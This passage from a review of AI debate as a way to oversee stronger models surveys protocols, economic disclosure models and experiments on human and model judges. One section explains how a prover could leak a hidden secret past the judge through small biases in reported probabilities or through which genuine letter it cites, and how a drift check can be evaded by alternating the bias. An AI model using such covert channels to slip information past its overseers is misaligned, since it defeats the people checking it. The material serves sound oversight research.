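The rewards also shrink quickly. With ρ = 4 and five splits, an honest prover is sure of a reward of only 1/4<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.0002. Developers would need on the order of 4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1,000, debates to get a useful signal from the rewards. They would need about 100,000 if the opponent instead picked one of ten subclaims at random at each split, as in ordinary recursive debate. If every step of an argument matters, ρ equals the number of subclaims and this advantage disappears.

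Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's. Their bound on its size is O(*q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>), where *n* is the length of the question and each unit may involve running the prover. The main achievement is that the bound doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are, since in an obfuscated argument they can be impossibly hard. But the bound is still very large. With ten subclaims, 2<sup>3*q*</sup> is about a billion. Detecting a prover that is wrong on 10% of questions in the example above would require η below 0.1/4<sup>6</sup>, which makes 1/η<sup>2</sup> more than a billion as well. A practical estimator may need far less than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

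### Barnes's objection

Barnes commented on the 2025 post that she was impressed by the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original account of the problem. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is difficult to accept the honest arguments that look just like them. The stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also thought the paper's title was misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

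Irving agreed that the result should not change anyone's view much on whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, was less sure, and thought the result should matter to people who had expected obfuscated arguments to threaten soundness too.

Pfau also proposed a way to measure how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. The debaters see a proof in a textbook, the judge does not, and the question is whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct but uses unusual techniques, so checking the steps doesn't show which proof is in the textbook. The honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clear, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

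The protocol rejects suspicious arguments and rewards the prover for finding better ones. The prover needs only one stable way of splitting a claim. In the fitness case, it would learn to cite the three medical sources instead of the 100 recordings. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claims at its base. But the neurologist, the pharmacy and the licensing doctor may all have relied on the same note from the employee's general practitioner, in which case a mistake in that note would affect all three. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

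In 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues defended the stability condition more directly. They argue that where human judgements are imprecise, people should distrust any conclusion that depends on an exact combination of many of them. Mathematics does depend on every step, so they suggest that debaters could write mathematical proofs in Lean for a computer to check, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This division is reasonable for mathematics and much of empirical science, but it leaves out contracts and eligibility rules, where one clause or one seizure can reverse the answer and no program can check the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases both debaters may know the right answer while the prover has no stable way to argue for it. They leave open whether a better protocol could do without the condition.

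Barnes gave two reasons for hope. One is that the problem may be rare, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument. She conceded that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The other is a possible protocol that would show whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument had a flaw. Mathematicians can often see quickly whether a lemma is right, but nobody can see whether a range of numbers contains a factor of a large number just by looking at it. With such a protocol, a judge could trust some long arguments in which every step matters. Prover-estimator debate does not try to distinguish these cases.

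### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol with trained language models. The prover and the estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, and debated multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Larger commercial models stood in for the judge. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every round and the prover after every fifth, to approximate a prover that commits to a strategy and an estimator that responds to it.

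The training did not produce truthful or robust reasoning. According to Guan and Hou, the provers exploited weaknesses in the estimator, or both sides settled into debates that conveyed nothing useful. They conclude that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium while ordinary training methods fail to reach it. They also argue that the models' small size does not fully explain the failure.

The experiment is weak evidence about larger systems. The completeness theorem assumes a prover that can answer every subclaim, and a model of this size probably cannot do so for long passages. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability, and the scoring counted these failures as perfect results. In the theory, the estimator plays directly against the prover for reward, but Guan and Hou trained it to match the larger models' verdicts on individual subclaims. Such verdicts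 would not be available for questions too hard for the judge. The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no usable way to find it, and their result is relevant to that gap.

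## What the judge can infer from silence and from selected truths

A claim that the opponent leaves unanswered may be true, or the opponent may lack the evidence to answer it. In the doubly efficient protocol, an unchallenged record stands, which is safe if the opponent would have found any error. An opponent who has seen only the fitness certificate would often have to stay silent whether or not the claim was true. The prover can also mislead without lying, by showing the judge only the pages of the file that help its case. Economists have studied such problems since at least the 1980s, because courts and regulators also depend on evidence from people with a stake in the decision.

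### When one biased party is enough

Suppose the employee took a fitness test scored from 1 to 5, and the employer considers all five scores equally likely. The prover can show the result sheet or keep quiet, and wants the employer to believe the score is high. If the employer took silence to mean an average score of 3, a prover with a 4 or a 5 would gain by showing the sheet. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a prover with a 3 would show it too. The same reasoning applies to a 2. Only a prover with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the sheet, so the employer learns the score whether or not the prover shows it.

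Economists call this *unravelling*. It works without an opponent, but only if the judge knows that the score exists, that the prover could show it, and which way the prover is biased.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences. If the decision-maker falls short of this, competition is not generally sufficient. But if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even remove the need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking.

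The last result favours debate, because debate is zero-sum and its judge may not know what to ask about. In the holiday example, the judge did not need to know about passports, because Bob wanted to win and so brought them up. However, opposed interests give the opponent only a motive to disclose, so if the opponent does not have the file, the judge again has to know what it should contain.

### When the ability to refute is enough

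*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) considers several informed speakers who address an uninformed decision-maker in turn and can prove only some of what they know. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule of inference that always leads the decision-maker to the full truth, even if the decision-maker knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the decision-maker knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little, because one of them will always gain by correcting a mistaken conclusion.

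For example, suppose the employee is either fit for any work, fit only for work on the ground, or unfit. No single page proves the right category, but each wrong one is ruled out by some page. The prover claims that the employee is fit for any work. The opponent produces the neurologist's letter, which rules this out, and claims that the employee is unfit. The prover then produces a physiotherapist's report that rules out "unfit". This leaves only the true answer, that the employee is fit only for work on the ground, even though both debaters argued for false ones.

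This works because both speakers have the file. If only the prover had it, the prover's first claim would have stood.

### Both sides silent

If the judge doesn't know what each side knows, silence is harder to interpret. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who sets the compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. The arbitrator can verify what the two parties submit but not what they know. Unravelling therefore fails, since a silent party may have no evidence to submit.

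Suppose the employee is equally likely to be fit or unfit. If the employee is fit, the prover can prove it with probability 0.9. If the employee is unfit, the opponent can prove it with probability 0.3. Neither can prove a falsehood, and each produces a proof whenever it has one.

| The employee is | What happens | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | The prover proves it | 45% |
| Fit | Both sides are silent | 5% |
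| Unfit | The opponent proves it | 15% |
| Unfit | Both sides are silent | 35% |

If both are silent, the probability that the employee is fit is

0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%.

A judge who considered only the opponent's silence would put the probability that the prover is right at 1/(1 + 0.7), or about 59%. Considering the prover's silence too reduces it to 12.5%, because a prover who is right nearly always has proof.

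The judge still has to rule in these cases. Ruling against the prover, the better-informed side, is wrong in 5% of all cases, and ruling for the prover is wrong in 35%. The doubly efficient protocol lets every unrefuted claim stand, so here it rules for the prover and makes seven times as many mistakes as it would by ruling against the prover.

### Placing the burden of proof

The side that loses when nobody proves anything bears the *burden of proof*. Let π be the probability that the employee is fit before anyone speaks, *p* the probability that the prover can prove it if true, and *q* the probability that the opponent can prove the opposite if true. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the judge should accept an unproven certificate only when

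π(1 − *p*) > (1 − π)(1 − *q*).

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.3, π would have to exceed 87.5%. At even odds, the judge should accept only if rejecting a fit employee is more than seven times as bad as accepting an unfit one.

When the two answers are equally likely, the better of the two rules is wrong in (1 − *m*)/2 of cases, where *m* is the larger of *p* and *q*. In the example, raising the opponent's chance of having proof from 0.3 to 0.8 would not reduce the error rate, because the judge already rules for the opponent when nobody has proof. A judge who knows which side is better informed may gain more by demanding proof from that side than by educating the other.

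Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares hearing two opposed parties with having the arbitrator investigate alone. He finds that hearing the parties is strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from assigning the burden of proof well, which lets the arbitrator learn from contests that look inconclusive. In the example, a judge who investigated alone and found proof 60% of the time, the average of the two sides' 90% and 30%, would have to guess in the other 40% of cases. The judge would be wrong in half of those, or 20% of all cases, compared with 5% for the debate. If each side had proof 60% of the time, the debate would have no such advantage, because the odds would be even when both sides were silent.

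*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models two advocates who each produce their most favourable piece of evidence, and a neutral investigator who takes the average of a sample. Neither method is always more accurate. For example, if ten measurements are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the midpoint between the highest and the lowest typically misses the true centre by about 0.06, and the average misses it by about 0.09. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the average is more accurate.

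Unequal information biases the midpoint. If one side can show the highest of nine such measurements and the other has only one to show, the values they report will average 0.9 and 0.5, so the midpoint will average 0.7, although the true centre is 0.5. A judge could correct for this by finding out how many measurements each side had.

### What the judge has to know

To place the burden correctly in the example, the judge needs to know which side is more likely to have proof when it is right. The exact probabilities affect only how confident the judge should be, but a judge who mixed up the two sides would accept every unproven certificate and be wrong in 35% of cases. A record of the files each debater received would help, but *p* and *q* also depend on whether a debater can find the relevant page and explain it. An opponent who has the 100 brain recordings but cannot tell which one shows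 a seizure has no proof to offer.

The judge also has to know that a debater would show any proof it had. Suppose the employee forbids the prover to open the file in half of all cases, whatever it contains. The prover's chance of producing proof of fitness then falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the probability that the employee is fit, given silence on both sides, is

0.55/(0.55 + 0.7) = 44%.

Ruling against the prover is still slightly better, but it is now wrong in 27.5% of all cases. If the judge didn't know about the employee's instruction, it would wrongly estimate only a 12.5% chance that the employee was fit. Placing the burden on the prover also pressures the employee to give up the privacy that withholding the file was meant to protect.

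### If evidence can be faked

In the example, a proof settles whether the employee is fit because neither side can prove a falsehood. Now suppose that whenever the prover has no real proof of fitness, it can forge a convincing one with probability 0.2, while the opponent cannot forge anything. If only the prover produces a proof, the employee is fit in about 87% of cases instead of all of them. If both sides are silent, the chance that the employee is fit is still 12.5%, because a prover without a real proof is as likely to be able to forge one when the employee is fit as when the employee is unfit. The judge is now wrong in 11% of all cases instead of 5%.

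If the prover could always forge a proof, the burden of proof would accomplish nothing, because the prover would always meet it. Only the opponent's silence would carry any information. The judge would then do best to accept every certificate that the opponent cannot refute, and would be wrong in 35% of cases.

When parties can fake evidence at a cost, the meaning of silence depends on that cost. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) models this situation. In equilibrium, at most one party testifies. A party testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter expected. Silence on both sides therefore suggests that the arbiter's expectation was about right, whereas in the worked example it favours one answer by seven to one.

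Evidence that people can fake may still be useful if it is harder to produce for those with something to hide. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* proposes a legal model in which how hard evidence is to produce depends on how a person behaved. He argues that evidence nobody can falsify is unlikely to be the best choice for such a system, even when it is available. However, his aim is to deter bad conduct, and finding the truth plays no direct role in that. A debate judge needs a correct verdict, and a language model can easily write a plausible medical letter. The judge therefore needs some way to authenticate documents, such as a signature from the clinic.

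### Debates in which every statement is true

A debater who can show only authentic documents can still choose which ones to show. Kovařík and Carey (2019) study this choice in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, using a model they call *feature debate*. A long list of features describes the world, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. They state answers *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, *N* each. They never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

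The judge starts with correct probabilities for all possible worlds and updates them on the revealed features. If the judge's final estimate is *e*, the first debater receives

|*e* − *a*<sub>2</sub>| − |*e* − *a*<sub>1</sub>|,

and the other debater loses the same amount. Each therefore wants its answer to be closer to the judge's estimate, which may not be the truth.

Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins if it depends on at most *N* features, because an honest debater can reveal them all without help. With *N* + 1 relevant features, the worst-case error can reach its maximum, and for some questions the average error is 1/2.

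Suppose an employee is fit if and only if they passed all ten tests, and the judge treats each result as a coin toss. The employee passed all ten, but each debater can reveal only six results. The honest debater reveals six passes, and the other reveals irrelevant facts. The judge still doesn't know the other four results, so they put the probability of fitness at 1/16, or about 6%. Both debaters do best by answering 6%, although the correct answer is 100%.

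This failure occurs only if the judge ignores that the debaters choose what to reveal, which Kovařík and Carey acknowledge is a simplification. An opponent who knew of a failed test would have revealed it, so a more strategic judge could infer from the opponent's silence that the employee had passed every test.

That inference depends heavily on what the opponent knows. The strategic judge must also remember that the prover picked which six passes to show. Of the 1,024 possible sets of results, 386 contain at least six passes, and only one of those contains ten. If the opponent certainly has the results, its silence rules out the other 385 and the claim is true. If there is only a 90% chance that it has them, the probability is

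1/(1 + 385 × 0.1) ≈ 2.5%.

A 10% chance that the opponent is uninformed is therefore enough to turn near-certainty into near-disbelief.

### Stalling and surprises

Other questions in feature debate are hard for the judge even if the judge thinks strategically. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd or an even number of ten entries are positive. A judge who considers each entry a coin toss stays at 50% until all ten have been revealed. If positive entries are rare, the judge is confident after every turn that no more will appear, so each new one switches the judge's confident answer between odd and even.

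A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a fact that looks damaging but has an innocent explanation. For example, the opponent might reveal that the employee takes an anti-seizure drug, and the prover then has to use a turn to show that the doctor prescribed it for migraine. If explaining away one fact takes *k* turns, a few such facts can use up the debate.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a test for some of these failures. Speaking last is an advantage when the judge's belief depends on the order of the arguments. If changing the order would move the final estimate by δ under optimal play, the error for some optimal answer is at least δ/2. A large order effect is therefore a warning, but a small one doesn't show that the debate found the truth. In the ten-test example, order makes no difference, yet the estimate is wrong by 94 percentage points.

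### Independent pieces of evidence

Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence for or against the answer. The judge can then express a belief as odds and multiply those odds by a factor for each new fact. Each debater reveals its strongest facts first, the order of speaking doesn't matter, and there is only one best answer to give. Any remaining error comes from evidence the two sides had no time to show.

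Suppose the odds start even, five facts each double the odds that an employee is fit, and two facts each halve them. The true odds are 8 to 1, or 89%. If each side has only two turns, the facts cancel out and the judge stays at 50%. With five turns each, the judge reaches 89%. The judge can also stop early, because later facts are no stronger than those already shown. If the losing side's latest fact doubled the odds in its favor and it has three turns left, it can multiply those odds by at most eight.

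A partial debate can also be accurate if most features have little effect on the answer. Kovařík and Carey consider a version in which each turn reveals one binary digit of one feature, and feature number *i* can change the answer by at most *L*/2<sup>*i*</sup>. According to their proof, the error is at most *L*(*n* + 2)/2<sup>*n*+1</sup> after each debater has taken *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns. For *n* = 10, each debater takes 55 turns and the error is below 0.6% of *L*.

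These results assume that both debaters see every feature. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with partial information as a possible extension but do not analyse it. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, and the file contains five facts that each double the odds of fitness and eight that each halve them. The full file then gives odds of 1 to 8, or 11%. If only the prover has the file, it can reveal just the five favourable facts, all of them true, and a judge who ignores selection reaches odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. An opponent who also had the file would bring the judge back to 11% by using eight turns to reveal the other eight facts. A sceptical judge who knew that the file held thirteen facts of equal weight could reach 11% without an opponent, by assuming that the eight missing facts were unfavourable.

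### Passing on a secret with small errors

A debater's choice of evidence can also affect what the judge learns about matters other than the verdict. Holland and colleagues give the example of a prover who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. They use the name *task-admissible latent optimisation* for pursuing such a hidden aim while doing well enough at the official task. The opponent has no incentive to object, because its reward depends only on the verdict.

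A fixed, unbiased procedure for choosing evidence can leak information. Suppose one department's records contain three letters that each prove the employee fit, and another department's contain one. A prover that picks one of these four letters at random always proves the claim, but three times out of four the letter comes from the department with more of them. An observer who sees which department the letter came from can use that to guess which department has more.

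Holland and colleagues prove their main results for the doubly efficient protocol with random oracle answers, in which the judge tolerates small errors in the prover's stated probabilities. They let *Q* be a secret fact, +1 or −1, such as whether the employee is pregnant. The prover estimates each probability honestly and then reports

estimate + Δ · *Q*,

which raises every report by Δ if the employee is pregnant and lowers it by Δ if not. If Δ is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* = ⌈150*K*⌉ as before, an honest opponent is very unlikely to win a challenge, and the chance that the judge accepts the claim changes by less than 1.4 percentage points.

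The reported probabilities determine how often entries in the record equal 1, so the record gradually reveals *Q*. Over *T* rounds, the information it conveys about *Q*, measured in bits, is at least

Ω(*h* · min{1, Δ<sup>2</sup>*T*}),

where *h* is the initial uncertainty about *Q* (one bit if both values are equally likely) and Ω(…) means "at least a constant multiple of". The theorem assumes that *Q* is genuinely uncertain and that every true probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99. The bias shifts the expected number of 1s by Δ*T*, while random variation in that number grows only as the square root of *T*. The shift therefore becomes visible after about 1/Δ<sup>2</sup> rounds.

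Holland and colleagues describe the growth as proportional to Δ*T* in their discussion, but their theorem and its proof give Δ<sup>2</sup>*T*. For *K* = 1, the undetected bias can be almost 1/2,400, so the secret emerges after about 5.8 million rounds, not 2,400. If every true probability is 1/2 and an observer knows this, the observer could then guess *Q* correctly about 98% of the time, but only by reading the whole record, which the judge in this protocol normally doesn't do. The measure counts information that someone could extract, whether or not the judge notices it.

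A challenge can reveal the secret much faster, because the judge then sees the exact probability the prover reported. Suppose the prover bases its estimate on ten samples and Δ is 0.03. Its honest estimate must be a multiple of 0.1, so a report of 0.43 means *Q* is +1, and a report of 0.47 means it is −1. Holland and colleagues mention coarser reports, shorter debates and limits on who can read the transcript as possible remedies, but each would need its own analysis.

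### Checking for drift across rounds

The remedy that Holland and colleagues do analyse lets the opponent challenge the prover's last *W* reports together. The judge estimates the true probability for each report, and the prover loses if its reports are off by at least 1/(4*d*√*W*) on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so honest sampling errors mostly disappear while a constant bias remains. For a true claim, an honest prover still wins with probability at least 3/5, while a prover with a constant bias of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins with probability at most 1/150.

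A window of 256 reports is enough to catch a bias of 1/(16*d*). But the judge needs 192*d*<sup>2</sup> log(100*W*) samples for each report in the window. For *K* = 1, that comes to about 11 billion human rulings, compared with about 20 million for a challenge to a single report. The prover can respond with a smaller bias, which reveals the secret more slowly. With a window of 10,000, the secret would emerge after about 225 million rounds, and a challenge would require about 600 billion rulings.

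The check also detects only a bias that keeps the same direction. A prover could add Δ · *Q* in odd rounds and subtract it in even rounds, so the errors cancel within every window. An observer who knew this pattern could recover *Q* just as easily. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee limits the strategy they studied and doesn't make the transcript confidential.

The large number of rounds is also specific to debates about probabilities. In a debate in ordinary language, a prover with two letters that each prove the employee is fit could cite the cardiologist's if she is pregnant and the physiotherapist's if she is not. Anyone who knew this code would learn the secret from a single choice. Both letters are genuine and support a correct verdict, so checking the prover's statements for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

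## Experiments on what debaters know and the judge does not

Most experiments on debate simulate a gap in ability between debaters and judge with a gap in information, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. Both debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. These experiments measure how much an informed opponent helps an uninformed judge, but don't test what happens when the opponent is uninformed too.

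### Judges who could search the story

Much of the evidence comes from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debate studies mostly use its science-fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long and obscure enough that judges can rarely answer from general knowledge. Experimenters keep two of the four answers to each question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one.

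Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had 14 writers read the stories. For each question, a writer argued for one of the two answers in up to 500 characters and picked one to three short extracts in support. The 194 judges also had access to the whole story, but for only 90 seconds. Depending on the round, they saw the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments. About half the questions had a wrong answer that tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, the extracts raised judges' accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7%).

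The writers had not replied to each other's arguments. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. When judges had the story and the extracts, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

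These judges could look for the answer themselves, so the debaters had less to contribute. The exchanges were also short and fixed in advance, so judges could not ask about points they were unsure of.

### Judges who never saw the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story at all, while both debaters had read it. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The scoring rewarded accurate probabilities and included a small penalty for each extra round.

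The comparison condition was *consultancy*, in which one expert argues to the judge without an opponent. The experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time and doubled the length limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. On average, the debates were also shorter (2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies) and revealed less of the story (3.5%, compared with 5.8%).

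Consultants quoted more per round than debaters did, but judges learned less from them. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters need less explicit evidence because a claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. A failure to refute supports the claim only if the opponent has read the story.

Their review of the judges' mistakes supports this explanation. In 52% of the incorrectly judged consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the incorrectly judged debates, the honest debater had the story but left out important evidence from it. Judges also caused some errors, for instance by ending a quarter of the incorrectly judged debates after one round, before either side could reply.

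The evidence for the ten-point advantage is only moderately strong. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the team added consultancy months after it began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time. The advantage also depends on how often the consultant argues for the wrong answer. Dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so an average accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest ones. If consultants were honest in 80% of cases and judges behaved the same way, accuracy with consultancy would be about 82%, nearly the same as with debate.

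When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges caught a dishonest GPT-4 consultant 87% of the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained better debates from AI systems with the same division of information. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge saw only the transcript. For each turn, the system drafted 16 arguments, and another model, which had not read the story either, picked the most persuasive. In the main human test, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions across debate and consultancy.

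| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed most of the gap for the model judge. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. A persuasive consultant can defend a false answer unopposed, whereas in debate the honest side improved more than the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues selected among drafts and did not train the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later reported training debaters.

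These results come from models already trained to be honest and helpful, which sometimes conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that debate may work less well with deceptive models.

### Checking a quotation against a text the judge cannot read

A judge who has not read the story cannot directly tell a real quotation from an invented one. Khan and colleagues addressed this with a simple program that has access to the full text. Debaters mark the words they present as quotations, and the program checks whether those exact words appear in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge is told to trust only the verified ones.

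The judge therefore has to trust the program and its copy of the story, but does not have to trust either debater. Khan and colleagues expect debate in general to need something similar. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out.

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of quotations, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was least accurate when the debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. Arguing let the dishonest debater explain evidence away. Similarly, judges in an earlier study by Parrish and colleagues did best with extracts and no arguments. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments because they considered quotations alone an unnatural format for people to read.

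The label guarantees only that the words occur in the text. Suppose the neurologist's letter reads, "There were no seizures until last spring." A prover could quote "There were no seizures" and receive a verified label. An opponent with the letter would quote the rest of the sentence, but one without it would see a genuine quotation and have no reason to object. Since the program ignores punctuation, it would also miss a misplaced comma, which can change the meaning of a contract.

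Quotations also cannot show that something is missing from a text. If the prover says that the file never mentions a seizure, no passage proves it, and the judge has to rely on the opponent to quote a passage that does. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to show with quotations. In 67% of them, the honest debater had chosen its quotations poorly, often overlooking one that would have settled the matter.

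Language models acting as judges occasionally believed quotations labelled unverified, despite their instructions. A safer program might not show the judge any quotation that fails the check.

### When the judge sees the same material

In the QuALITY experiments, debaters help the judge by supplying parts of a text the judge lacks and by exposing each other's false claims. Comparing a judge who sees a debate with one who gets no help measures both effects together. Giving the judge the same material as the debaters removes the first effect.

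Khan and colleagues tested debate on ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 in every role. On every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, debate did worse than the best method of having GPT-4 answer alone. Claude 2, a weaker judge, did not benefit from GPT-4's debates either. Khan and colleagues think that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can ignore the transcript and solve the problem itself, and that debaters often struggled to build a convincing case for a wrong answer.

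Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested a wider range of tasks, again with weaker models judging stronger ones. In some tasks, only the debaters could read the source text. In others, which covered mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks when the consultant's side was assigned at random. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the text was hidden from the judge, but results were mixed on the other tasks.

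Making a consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time is a harsh test of consultancy, because an AI system in ordinary use would choose its own answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the AI systems choose which answer to defend. Judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy, which suggests that an opponent helps even when the AI systems aren't forced to argue for wrong answers.

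### Five pairings on code and logic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an opponent helps a judge who sees everything the debaters see. The prover, which they call the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The opponent, which they call the critic, was the same model as the prover. The judge, a weaker model, had to decide whether the solution was correct. All three saw the problem and the solution, but none saw the hidden tests that determined whether the solution was correct.

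The opponent could agree with the prover if it thought the solution was right, so the game was not zero-sum. In the consultancy condition, the prover defended its own solution and nobody commented on it. The code test used 976 competition problems, and the logic test used the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each puzzle, a solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

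The results are in *macro-F1*, the average of two scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. Each score penalises both misses and false alarms. A judge that approves everything can still have high plain accuracy. If 70% of solutions are correct, its accuracy is 0.70 but its macro-F1 is only about 0.41, because it never recognises an incorrect solution.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 (95% interval) | Judge did its own checking in consultancy | Judge did its own checking in debate |
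|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

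The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy, so the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The successful pairings therefore gained between about 7 and 16 points.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. First, the opponent has to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two pairings that failed, opponent and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening. Second, the judge has to check the opponent's objection rather than just report it. The checking rates in the table come from a review of correct verdicts. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge worked through the problem itself in 82% of these verdicts after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate, when it tended to summarise what each side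 had said.

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For a developer who uses the verdicts as a training signal, accepting fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more of them.

An opponent's agreement could also be informative. Opus 4.5, judging alone, rejected many correct solutions that it could not have found on its own. Seeing the opponent's opening view raised its acceptance rate by 33.3 percentage points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

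Nearly all the benefit came from this opening view. Judges reached the same decision with and without the two sides' replies to each other in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant instead of an opponent made no measurable difference on one code pairing and made the judge worse on the other.

### What five pairings can show

Five pairings are enough to show that debate can help a judge who sees everything. Debate helped in three of them, and in each the interval excludes zero by a wide margin. The other two do not rule out an effect, but Elasky and colleagues calculate that a gain of more than about three to five points would probably have shown up.

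The explanation for the split is less certain. Elasky and colleagues considered at least three measures that might explain it: the judge's own ability to solve the problems, how much better the debaters were at checking solutions than at producing them, and how much better the opponent was than the judge at checking. Only the last separated the successes from the failures. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the two failures last among the five pairings one time in ten. If all three measures were unrelated to debate and to each other, the chance that at least one would do so is about 27%. Elasky and colleagues call their condition a well-supported hypothesis rather than an established law.

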